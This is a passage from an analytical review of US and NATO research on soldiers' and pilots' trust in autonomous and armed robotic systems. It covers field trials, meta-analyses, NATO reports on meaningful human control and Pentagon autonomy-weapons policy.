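*Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, by Brewer, Cerame and colleagues, outlines the Army's Wingman programme, which paired an armed robotic vehicle with a crewed command vehicle. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) tested cadets at West Point in the programme's simulator, which used the real vehicle's driving and weapon software to control a simulated vehicle on a virtual range.

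One cadet in each pair drove the robot, either by remote control or by letting the software follow a route. The other operated the weapon. The software could help find targets and keep the gun on them, but the cadet decided when to fire. A retired master gunner from the research team acted as commander, and the researchers simulated the other two crew positions.

The researchers recruited 48 cadets but analysed data from only 24 because of technical faults, absences and lack of time. After five minutes of instruction and a practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and 50 in the second. Under the Army's scoring rules, an engagement is worth up to 100 points and a crew needs 70 to qualify.

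The average scores were 61.5 in the first exercise and 64.6 in the second, a difference that was not significant. Cadets qualified on 27 of 60 engagements in the first exercise and 31 of 60 in the second. Every pair had the longer time limit first, so practice may have made up for the shorter limit in the second exercise.

Average ratings of readiness, confidence and trust mostly fell between 5.3 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the weapon's autonomy was lower, at 4.42 among weapon operators and 4.63 among drivers. In the second exercise, crews that hit targets faster reported more trust in the weapon software, and Schaefer and colleagues infer that success was a main source of trust. But crews that already trusted the software may have used it more freely and so hit targets faster. The statistics are also doubtful, because the report gives a p value of 0.060 for a correlation of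 −0.627 across 12 crews, and a correlation that strong should give about 0.03.

The evidence for team cohesion is weaker. Schaefer and colleagues took positive correlations between questionnaire items about readiness, confidence and trust as a sign that team members were cohesive. But they calculated the correlations separately for drivers and weapon operators. The results show that cadets who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too, but they do not show whether partners agreed or worked well together.

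The team also trained a program to use wristband data to detect whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version was 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only the wristband's motion sensor, so it probably detected hand movements rather than a mental state.

Schaefer and colleagues called their study exploratory, but the U.S. Army announced that crew members and intelligent agents had "demonstrated trust and cohesion". Its press release also refers to "an actual live-fire exercise", although the cadets had fired only at virtual targets.

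### Live fire at Fort Carson

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired live ammunition from robotic vehicles in the first phase of the Army's Soldier Operational Experiment. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers from one platoon. Four operated two crewed demonstrator vehicles. The other eight sat inside the demonstrators and controlled the robotic vehicles in pairs, each with a driver (called the "operator" in the study) and a gunner. All 12 trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

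| Robot crew | 1 | 2 (attack) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 689 |
| Crew 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Crew 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |
| Crew 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |

The crews qualified on 23 of 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, took too long to find targets and to destroy them. Brewer and colleagues give crew 3's total as 684, but the scores add up to 689.

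The soldiers did much better than the cadets, by about 18 points overall, but they were defending in six of the seven engagements, which is easier. Soldiers averaged 83 in defence and 70 in attack, while cadets averaged 71 and 51. The soldiers' lead was therefore about 12 points in defence and 19 in attack, though each soldier crew attacked only once.

The soldiers' good shooting did not come with high trust.

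| Average rating | Robot operators | Robot gunners | Demonstrator operators | Demonstrator gunners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in cameras and other awareness systems (0–100) | 25.9 | 50.6 | 52.3 | 42.9 |
| Robot is intelligent (1–7) | 2.14 | 3.50 | | |
| Robot is safe (1–7) | 1.86 | 3.67 | | |
| Robot is trustworthy (1–7) | 1.57 | 3.50 | | |
| Robot's autonomous capability (1–7) | 1.43 | 2.00 | | |
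| Gunnery questionnaire (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.34 | 2.15 | 2.66 |

The ratings came from very few people. The robot operators' averages are consistent with seven questionnaires (2.14 is 15 divided by 7) and the gunners' with six. Only eight soldiers ran the robots, so some of them probably answered more than once.

Technical faults in the vehicle displays left soldiers less aware of their surroundings. The robots drove slowly in autonomous mode, partly for safety reasons, and many functions were unfinished. In reviews after the exercises, soldiers said they were unsure whether the systems were reliable. Brewer and colleagues suspect that soldiers also had difficulty seeing why a system had failed.

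Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training, so we can learn little about the autonomy from their gunnery scores. Their reluctance to use the autonomy counts as disuse only if it would have done those tasks well. Brewer and colleagues don't report how often it worked, so the soldiers' low trust may have been well calibrated.

The robotic vehicle's gunners rated its autonomous capability poorly even though they did not use its autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' ratings. F-16 pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS spread similarly, through stories from colleagues. A laboratory study that tests people one at a time would miss this effect.

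The researchers also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up about 6–8% of the crews' speech, compared with 2.7% in ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run they made up only about 4%, and the researchers suggest that such words may indicate how well a team is working. But a crew that can't find its target has less to say about seeing it, so an evaluator may learn nothing more from the word count than from the score.

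An undated gunnery experiment at Fort Benning, Georgia, compared a four-person crew of soldiers with one of Marines. AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems* reports that exchanges between commander and gunner made up almost half of the soldiers' talk and about 35% of the Marines'. The Marines spread their conversation more evenly and scored lower, but they were also less familiar with the task, which could explain both differences. The ARL scientist Anthony Baker had to transcribe the recordings himself because speech recognition worked poorly with vehicle noise, jargon and people talking over each other.

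Brewer (2023), in *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams*, criticised existing methods for depending on expensive, infrequent scripted evaluations. To assess crews more cheaply, ARL was developing the Toolkit for Continuous Assessment of Teams to accompany its Trust Toolkit. The new toolkit replays crew and vehicle data together, so that soldiers can see in a review what the autonomy was doing when they took over from it.

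### Armed drones and a four-legged robot

The Army wanted soldiers to try robots early. *Soldiers getting constant practice with new robotic vehicles*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes Ross Coffman, the general in charge of the vehicle effort, as saying that "soldiers must touch the equipment". The largest later set of trials was for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Pentagon established in 2023. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe six events with 114 soldiers, which an Army armaments laboratory ran for the centre.

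| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned attacks with current weapons and with the robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled drones, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Operated a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Used systems against a live opponent with simulated munitions over three weeks |
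| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or operated a four-legged robot with a gun |

Equipment failures disrupted the live-fire event. The drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot was supposed to fire live rounds at fixed targets, but it malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators aligned the weapon and completed a round of practice.

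These breakdowns let the researchers study trust during real failures. They had divided the 18 drone users into three groups that experienced different levels of success, and gave them questionnaires before and after training and after using the drones. Comparing the groups would help show whether soldiers' trust followed the drones' performance. Mezzacappa and colleagues don't report the questionnaire scores because they were still analysing the data.

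The team also wrote its own questionnaire, because existing ones came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little operational experience. Soldiers compared AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as covering a flank and avoiding friendly fire. A factor analysis of answers from the virtual, force-on-force and engineering events produced four dimensions, one of which the researchers could not interpret. They concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, partly because some items were confusing or asked two things at once.

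### Measuring pilots' trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested how far pilots would trust AI to fly in a dogfight. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) connects the programme to plans for pilots to lead teams of drones. To lead a team, a pilot must be able to attend to the wider battle while software handles some of the flying.

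While the AI controlled the aircraft, the pilot managed another task, such as directing a mission. The researchers measured trust by how the pilot divided attention between that task and the flying. The more a pilot trusts the AI, the more time they should spend looking at the task instead of checking the aircraft and the opponent or taking the controls.

SoarTech, a US software company, led the first phase of the trust measurement, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa as partners. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the team modelled trust from pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data. The Operator Performance Laboratory's *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting* describes the university's share of the work.

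Test pilots flew in the laboratory's L-29 jet trainers. The AI generated commands for a safety pilot to carry out, according to the web article *Automating Flight Control*. Cockpit sensors recorded the test pilots' physiological responses, and the researchers wanted to track where those pilots pointed their heads and eyes. The laboratory's director, Tom Schnell, also briefed DARPA on whether pilots trusted the AI or took control from it, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

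DARPA considered a measure from self-driving cars, the average number of miles between human takeovers. Like a raw count of accepted recommendations, this average doesn't show whether the operator was right. A pilot who steps in only when the AI is failing and one who steps in only when it is flying well could have the same average.

Halldale reports that the next step was to compare pilots' trust with the AI's actual capabilities, and that SoarTech intended to continue the work under an AFRL contract. The comparison is essential because gaze alone is an ambiguous sign of trust. A pilot may watch the opponent out of habit, or look down at the second task because it is difficult.

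The flight experiments were small. In one, nine evaluation pilots flew nine combat scenarios while researchers recorded their gaze, workload and performance on a mission-management task. Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* tested a system intended to direct a pilot's attention to the right place. The aircraft performed real combat manoeuvres, but the AI agent's control was simulated. With the system on, pilots performed their other tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the agent more. The higher trust was an improvement only if the simulated agent was reliable enough to justify it. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis at Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined related questions.

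In December 2022, the programme's software controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in test flights over California, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. Smith and Schnell's results come from simulated control, so they may not predict how pilots react when software actually flies the aircraft.

Gibbs and colleagues (2024), cited by Scielzo and Lin, have since trained a preliminary model to classify trust from drone operators' eye movements. The training data included the operators' own real-time trust ratings from the simulated tornado search. Those ratings had no meaningful relation to mission success, so even a model that reproduced them exactly would not show whether an operator trusted the drones at the right times.

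### Comparing live trials with simulators

The Fort Carson soldiers gave their robot lower ratings than the cadets gave the simulated one. The ratings are not directly comparable because the two groups answered different questions, but the way each study handled failures probably explains part of the gap. Researchers at West Point dropped participants whose sessions had technical faults, while the soldiers at Fort Carson were judging a system that included faulty displays.

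This also limits how far a vehicle designer can rely on the transparency experiments. In the IMPACT study, the agent's explanations were always accurate and the display always worked. A soldier whose screen freezes gets no explanation and needs to know whether the robot has stopped too. The Autonomous Squad Member study found that trust falls after an error and recovers slowly. That fits the soldiers' caution, but nobody at Fort Carson tracked their trust through a particular failure and recovery.

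Live trials also involve physical danger. A faulty armed robot can hurt someone, and a pilot dogfighting in a real aircraft can crash. The danger is less than in war, since targets on a gunnery range don't return fire and the L-29 carried a safety pilot. Participants nevertheless had more reason to be careful than students who earned course credit for directing a simulated convoy.

Researchers can seldom tell what caused a result in a live exercise. At Fort Carson, no comparison crew completed the same course in an ordinary vehicle or with the robot's autonomy switched off. With only four crews, the averages also depended heavily on who took part. The average total was 568 with crew 7 and 658 without it.

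Repeating an exercise doesn't show why trust ratings differ if engineers improve the machine in between. If a second platoon rates a robot two points higher a year later, the robot may have become more reliable, the training may have improved, or the new soldiers may like robots more. AFRL could not separate similar influences in its three-year study of Auto-GCAS.

Mezzacappa and colleagues built their virtual environment from live and tabletop events. It used the same terrain and controllers, and reproduced mistakes that operators and machines had made. Researchers can then show every soldier the same failure and change only the warning before it. To apply the results to the real machine, they also need a record of how often that failure occurs in the field and what the operator could see at the time.

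## Literature reviews and NATO panel reports

Most of the laboratories' experiments on trust involved between a dozen and a few hundred people, too few for any one experiment to settle much. A meta-analysis averages the numerical results of many studies, usually giving larger ones more weight. The Army Research Laboratory funded an early meta-analysis of trust in robots, and one of the laboratory's scientists, Jessie Chen, helped write it. NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel and the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have instead asked groups of experts to judge the evidence.

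### Pooling studies of trust in robots

An effect size measures how strongly two variables are related, or how far apart two groups are, in units that don't depend on the questionnaire a study used. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Cohen's d, which suits experiments, is the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If d is 0.71, about 76% of people in the more trusting group score above the average member of the other group.

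For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Hancock, Billings and colleagues searched databases and the Army laboratory's technical reports, and asked experts for anything they had missed. They found 29 papers from 1996 to 2010. To qualify, a study had to measure trust as an outcome, concern a robot rather than a decision aid, let people watch or work with the robot, and report enough numbers to calculate an effect size. Ten papers qualified for the analysis of correlations and 11 for the analysis of experiments.

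Hancock and colleagues sorted the factors that might affect trust into features of the robot, the human and the environment, with the environment covering the team and the task. They divided the robot's features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, closeness and resemblance to a person. Performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, and attributes only 0.03. In the experiments, the effect size (d) was 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes. They concluded that a robot's performance was the strongest influence on trust.

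### How firm the 2011 result is

The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.34 runs from 0.25 to 0.43, but it makes the estimate look more precise than it is because it allows only for chance in who took part. It assumes that all five studies measured the same underlying correlation, and the paper's own variance figures show that they did not. Chance accounts for about 3% of the variation among the five results, while a common rule of thumb is to treat studies as alike only when it accounts for at least 75%.

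Each range in the table below is the average plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of (variance of the results ÷ number of studies), using the paper's variances. The ranges allow for differences between studies, but they are rough because so few studies give a poor estimate of the variance.

| Factor | Average r (studies) | Range for r | Average d (studies) | Range for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
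| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.03 to 0.49 | 0.71 (11) | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | −0.08 to 0.56 | 0.67 (8) | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | −0.23 to 0.91 | 0.71 (2) | |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | −0.22 to 0.28 | 0.47 (8) | 0.12 to 0.82 |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | −0.22 to 0.44 | 0.47 (5) | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.19 to 0.37 | −0.02 (2) | |

On this calculation, the correlation between performance and trust could be zero or very strong. One possible cause of the spread is that the category mixes factors that should raise trust, such as reliability, with factors that should lower it, such as a high failure rate. If the researchers didn't reverse the sign of the correlations for the second group, they were averaging positive and negative numbers that reflect the same relationship. They don't report whether they reversed it.

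The experimental results are more robust. The effect of the robot's features stays well above zero, and the two experiments on performance agree closely (0.71 and 0.74). But two studies are too few to rank performance above attributes, since the range for attributes includes 0.71. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that the small number makes the performance figure less stable.

The evidence on human characteristics is weaker still. It comes from two experiments, one with an effect of 0.01 and the other with a large effect of −0.88, yet the paper gives their average as −0.02. If the researchers weighted the experiments by size, about 195 of the 202 participants would have to come from the first to produce that figure, so it may well be a mistake. Hancock and colleagues warn that the shortage of studies doesn't show that human characteristics are unimportant, and they list training, workload,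 experience and self-confidence among the gaps in the research.

The robots in the pooled studies were also very different from combat robots. They included a health assistant for older adults and a robotic interface for the home, and several experiments tested how a robot's presence or appearance affects people. A soldier who doubts an armed robot risks much more, whether or not they use it, than someone who stops talking to a home robot because they dislike its manner. The soldier may also pay less attention to the robot's manner.

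### What soldiers did with robots in Iraq

Two stories from the field in the 2011 paper show how much soldiers' trust could vary. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. In 2007 the Army sent an armed robot called SWORD to Iraq, where soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

Hancock and colleagues treat unused robots as a problem of trust and recommend training that encourages trust in specific robots, from the start of design until field use. This seems to be the wrong lesson for SWORD. An armed robot that moves unexpectedly deserves little trust, and soldiers who didn't use it may have judged it correctly. Training would have helped only after engineers had fixed the fault, or if the soldiers thought the fault was more common than it was.

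The meta-analysis can't separate these cases because every effect size in it treats more trust as the positive direction. It shows that people tend to trust better robots more, which calibrated trust requires. But it doesn't show whether they put the right amount of trust in a robot that works 90% of the time, or whether they check it at the right moments. Almost all the studies measured trust by asking participants once, after the interaction, so they give little information about reliance.

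### The later meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), led by Kristin Schaefer, widened the search from robots to automation in general. The average difference between pairs of conditions was 0.48 on a measure close to d (164 differences from 30 studies), and the average correlation was 0.34 (63 correlations from 16 studies). Features of the automation had larger effects (a difference of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.41) than features of the human (0.49 and 0.16). But the human features also had a clear effect, whereas earlier work with fewer studies had given the impression that people's own characteristics hardly matter.

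An earlier review reached a similar conclusion. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, covered 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 studies in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. They divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, situational trust varies with conditions such as workload, and learned trust comes from experience of a system. These layers may conflict, for example in a pilot who generally likes automation, is tired tonight and saw the system fail last week. The review included studies of trust-related behaviour as well as of trust itself, which made its evidence broader than the 2011 paper's but mixed people's attitudes with their actions.

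*Evolving Trust in Robots*, which appeared online in 2020, updated the 2011 analysis and had a co-author from AFRL. It kept the division into human, robot and context and identified further influences on trust. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, in *How and why humans trust* (2023), then pooled research on trust in general, with co-authors from both the Air Force and Army laboratories. In experiments, the best predictors were the reputation of the person or thing being trusted and its closeness to the person trusting it. The finding on reputation fits the experience of the F-16 pilots, whose trust in Auto-GCAS grew partly through stories of saves. It also fits a remark in the 2011 paper that a bad reputation had left some military robots unused in their boxes.

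Overlapping groups of researchers wrote these analyses, and the later ones build on the earlier. Their agreement that performance matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. Experiments that vary performance directly provide better support. In Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study, for example, trust was much higher when the advice was mostly accurate.

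A team outside the military laboratories reached a related conclusion in 2024. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* examined whether the kind of risk people face changes how much a robot's features affect trust. It recommends improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. The statistics give this only modest support. The model comparing the kinds of risk was not significant, and although the model treating each kind separately was, this may show only that some effects were above zero, not that one kind of risk matters more than another.

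### Seventy-six studies of teams

Human-autonomy teaming was harder to review because researchers did not agree on what counts as a team. O'Neill, an organisational psychologist at the University of Calgary, explains in slides published by the National Academies that he undertook his review because the literature seemed scattered, authors mixed their terms, and nobody had yet done a systematic review or a broad meta-analysis.

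*Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2020) covers 76 empirical articles that met its definition of a human–autonomy team. Most of the research took place in laboratories. The variables studied were the agent's characteristics, team composition, the task, individual differences, training and communication. The review groups findings by theme and doesn't average them, which is sensible because the studies measured outcomes as different as the number of messages between crew members and whether people liked the robot.

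The review most stresses the lack of research on why a change in the team alters its results. In the synthetic-pilot trial, for instance, the software's weakness showed in the crews' coordination, not in their scores. Designers of the next version would need to know which messages the software failed to anticipate and whether the crew compensated by working harder.

Chung, Holder and colleagues, in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming* (2024), found that 68 studies had used just 25 testbeds, the simulators or games in which participants work with an agent. They classified each by nine features, including who leads, who has authority, how members communicate and how long the team lasts. Reusing a testbed saves money and makes studies easier to compare. But studies that share a simulator may all repeat a result that depends on its rules, such as a limited message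 vocabulary or a ban on leaving one's station. These reviews cannot make up for a shortage of studies in the field, because they can only summarise the experiments that researchers have chosen to run.

### How a NATO group produces a report

NATO's panel relies on people working in the field to review the evidence. Nations usually begin with an exploratory team, which has about a year to decide whether a subject deserves a full research task group. The panel also organises symposia, where researchers from the member nations present papers, and smaller workshops. It numbers all these activities in one sequence, so HFM-300 is a symposium and HFM-330 is a task group.

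Members of a NATO group report on their own countries' projects, look for common problems and write the final report together. For example, *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Supporting Dynamically Adjustable Collaboration*, NASA's update to the group HFM-247, describes NASA's progress on its own four goals. The first is a conceptual model in which automation communicates with operators in terms of goals and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations, so that operators' trust is calibrated.

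| Activity | Subject | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| HFM-078, task group | Human factors of uninhabited military vehicles | A review of national work |
| HFM-170, task group | One operator supervising several uninhabited systems | A collection of methods and national demonstrations |
| HFM-247, task group | Human-autonomy teaming | A synthesis of national projects |
| HFM-300, symposium | Human-autonomy teaming | Conference papers, some with new national data |
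| HFM-322, workshop | Meaningful human control of AI | Expert discussion |
| HFM-330, task group | Meaningful human control of AI | A list of 17 methods and a model |
| HFM-377, symposium | Meaningful human control in information warfare | Conference papers and recommendations |

None of the groups is known for a joint experiment in which several nations tested the same interface on their own troops. Such an experiment could show whether a display that helps American operators also helps German or British ones. The symposia made public some national data that might otherwise have stayed in internal reports. Dstl evaluated the 2018 symposium, HFM-300. It knew the subject well, but because it funded teaming research, it had an interest in the subject being seen as important.

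### From supervising vehicles to controlling AI

The subjects in the table have changed with the technology. The early groups studied how many uncrewed vehicles one person could manage, and HFM-247 studied how people and machines could share a task. Later activities have focused on how people can keep control of systems that choose much of their own behaviour.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* presents the conclusions of HFM-330 after about four years of work. NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says the report describes broad agreement that future battlefields need meaningful human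 control, but disagreement over what it means in practice.

This description of its contents relies on Nordic Defence Sector's summary of a NATO press release. The group argues that control depends on people, machines and organisations, and requires action at every stage from design to use, rather than being a property that a system either has or lacks. The 17 methods include design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training within organisations. A "holistic bowtie model" connects what happens to an individual operator with the system, the organisation and society.

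The Patriot shootdowns show why evaluators need to look beyond the controls. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, so an evaluator who checked only the controls would have concluded that humans were in control. The evaluator would also have had to examine the computer's wrong label, the time available and the crew's training to see how little control the crew had.

The approach's breadth also makes it hard to use. The group says no single solution suits every system, which is surely right, and hopes its methods will become a basis for further research into practical ones. But a programme manager who can fund only three methods would still want to know which three work best for a drone that selects targets.

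Human control also serves several purposes, and these can conflict. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for the HFM-377 symposium that draws on the group's work, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments as reasons to involve people. Requiring a person to approve every interception of an incoming missile may satisfy a legal adviser but slow the defence. If the operator has no time to look before approving, the requirement also does little for safety.

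The symposium ended with a call for more research on how people and AI interact and for better measures of meaningful human control. NATO's account of the event includes a warning that human factors could again be the first thing sacrificed for speed. Researchers have had similar trouble measuring trust since the Jian scale, but control may be easier to test. An evaluator can insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operator stops in time, regardless of how the operator feels about the machine.

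### The National Academies' study for the Air Force laboratory

AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing sponsored the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The study concerns command and control across several domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace, where the military wants AI to process data, plan missions and predict targets faster. According to the study, the AI has to work well as a teammate and also be reliable and robust across many possible missions, since a good interface can't make up for failures when the enemy does something new.

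The National Academies committee was independent of the laboratory but not of the research field. Its chair, Mica Endsley, was a former chief scientist of the Air Force, and her account of situation awareness underlies the Army's transparency model. Its members included John Lee, whose advice on displays also shaped that model; Nancy Cooke, co-author of the interviews with two Army majors; and Nathan McNeese, who ran the synthetic-pilot experiments. They were well placed to spot gaps in the research but perhaps less likely to ask whether the idea of the machine as a teammate was worth pursuing.

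The National Academies concluded that much more research was needed to find effective ways to train human-AI teams. Lessons from all-human teams would help, but people also have to learn what to expect from an AI and how far to trust it. In 2006, after studying the training of Patriot crews, Hawley's team had asked the Army for research on a similar problem.

The committee also stressed how a team divides its work and how that division changes over time. Both strongly affect workload, situation awareness and success, in routine and new situations. The British PACT levels were an early attempt to settle both before take-off, but a rule that works in routine flying may fail in a situation planners did not foresee.

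The study set out 57 research goals, and the Air Force laboratory does not seem to have replied to them publicly point by point. The Navy found the list too long for its purposes, so it held a workshop at its information warfare centre in the Pacific, where 23 experts chose five priorities over different time frames. The Navy had a practical reason to narrow the list, since many of its earlier decision aids had failed because of technical faults, poor usability or little relevance to the mission.

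## Adoption in American doctrine and acquisition

A military department can take up research on trust in five ways. A policy may mention trust, or it may cite a laboratory's result, which at least shows that its writers knew the research. Engineers may change a design because of a finding. Testers may adopt a method for measuring trust or reliance. An acquisition office may write a requirement with a threshold that the manufacturer must meet. These need not happen in order. For example, the engineers of Auto-GCAS based their nuisance budget on flights with pilots, without any policy on trust.

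Similar wording in a policy and a study is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because officials and psychologists can reach the same sensible advice independently. A citation is better evidence, and so is a number that only one study produced, such as the 1.5-second nuisance budget.

### The directive on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

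The clause closest to the laboratories' work concerns the interface. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give "traceable feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The May 2017 amendment kept this wording. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaces "traceable" with "transparent" and gives an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

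The new example describes a real need, since a display that clearly showed the launchers were in automatic mode might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. Lyons's 2013 model of what a robot should convey also includes who is responsible for which task. But the directive cites neither Lyons nor the Patriot studies, and its 15 references are all official policies, manuals and standards.

The 2023 directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but it does not use the word "trust." The confidence it refers to is the department's, which is different from an operator's willingness to rely on the weapon. Crews could refuse to use a weapon that passed every test, or use it without ever questioning it.

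The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) published the directive with notes by Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 version. He points out a new requirement that technology be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". He attributes it to the spread of deep learning, whose workings are hard to explain, and to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. By his account, the language therefore came from AI ethics policy, not from the experiments on agent transparency. "Relevant personnel" could mean engineers or accident investigators as well as operators, and an explanation that works for an auditor with a week to study it may be useless to a gunner with ten seconds.

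The directive comes closest to the idea of calibrated trust in its training requirements. The services have to review training and doctrine periodically so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions. Hawley's team recommended much the same for Patriot crews in 2006, but it is unclear from the directive whether its writers had those crews in mind.

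None of these provisions sets a threshold. If eight out of ten operators can correctly state what a weapon will do next, a tester cannot tell from the directive whether the interface is "readily understandable". The directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and "concrete, testable requirements", so any numbers have to come from other documents.

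Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review they must verify that interfaces, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgement. A laboratory test of reliance would suit this requirement well, but there is little sign that the reviews have created demand for one. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. Reviews may have taken place since 2019 without being announced.

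The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases by engaging targets such as missiles during sudden or massed attacks, if an operator can intervene. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify when it is defending against ballistic missiles. It would still have to meet the rules on interfaces, testing and training, but three senior officials would not have to check that it did. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

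### The order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in national security. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum gave the secretary 90 days to update the weapons directive and required an annual review after that. The memorandum also ordered a curriculum to teach national security staff about AI's capabilities and limitations. One of its four pillars, "assurance", calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These are properties of the machine, and operators could still misjudge a system that had all of them.

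The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No updated directive seems to have become public by early December.

The new version's scope will matter as much as its wording on interfaces. The present directive covers only weapons, so it excludes unarmed vehicles. It also excludes agents that only recommend a convoy's route, as RoboLeader did, and many of the agents in the laboratories' transparency experiments. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. They write that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands it.

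If the Pentagon accepted this argument, the makers of targeting software would have to meet the directive's rules on understandable interfaces and training. That would bring the policy closer to the situation the laboratories have studied most, in which a person accepts or rejects a machine's advice. Bondar and Mande base their argument on military advantage and accountability, not trust.

### Trust as a tenet of responsible AI

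Trust appears by name in the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, and the department's implementation plan followed in 2022. Mezzacappa and colleagues quote the second tenet, "ensure warfighter trust". It calls for education and training, and for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, user feedback and measures of an algorithm's confidence in its output.

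Trying to "ensure" trust is a different goal from calibrating it. A programme could pursue the tenet by persuading soldiers to trust a poor system, although the rest of the sentence asks for capabilities that are "trusted and trustworthy", which counts against this reading. The IMPACT experiments give some support for showing an algorithm's confidence, but the RoboLeader results suggest that a confidence figure may help only if the soldier knows how to use it.

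The tenets are also weak as an instrument. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises what one official from each project told the auditors:

| Answer | Officials (of 10) |
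|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

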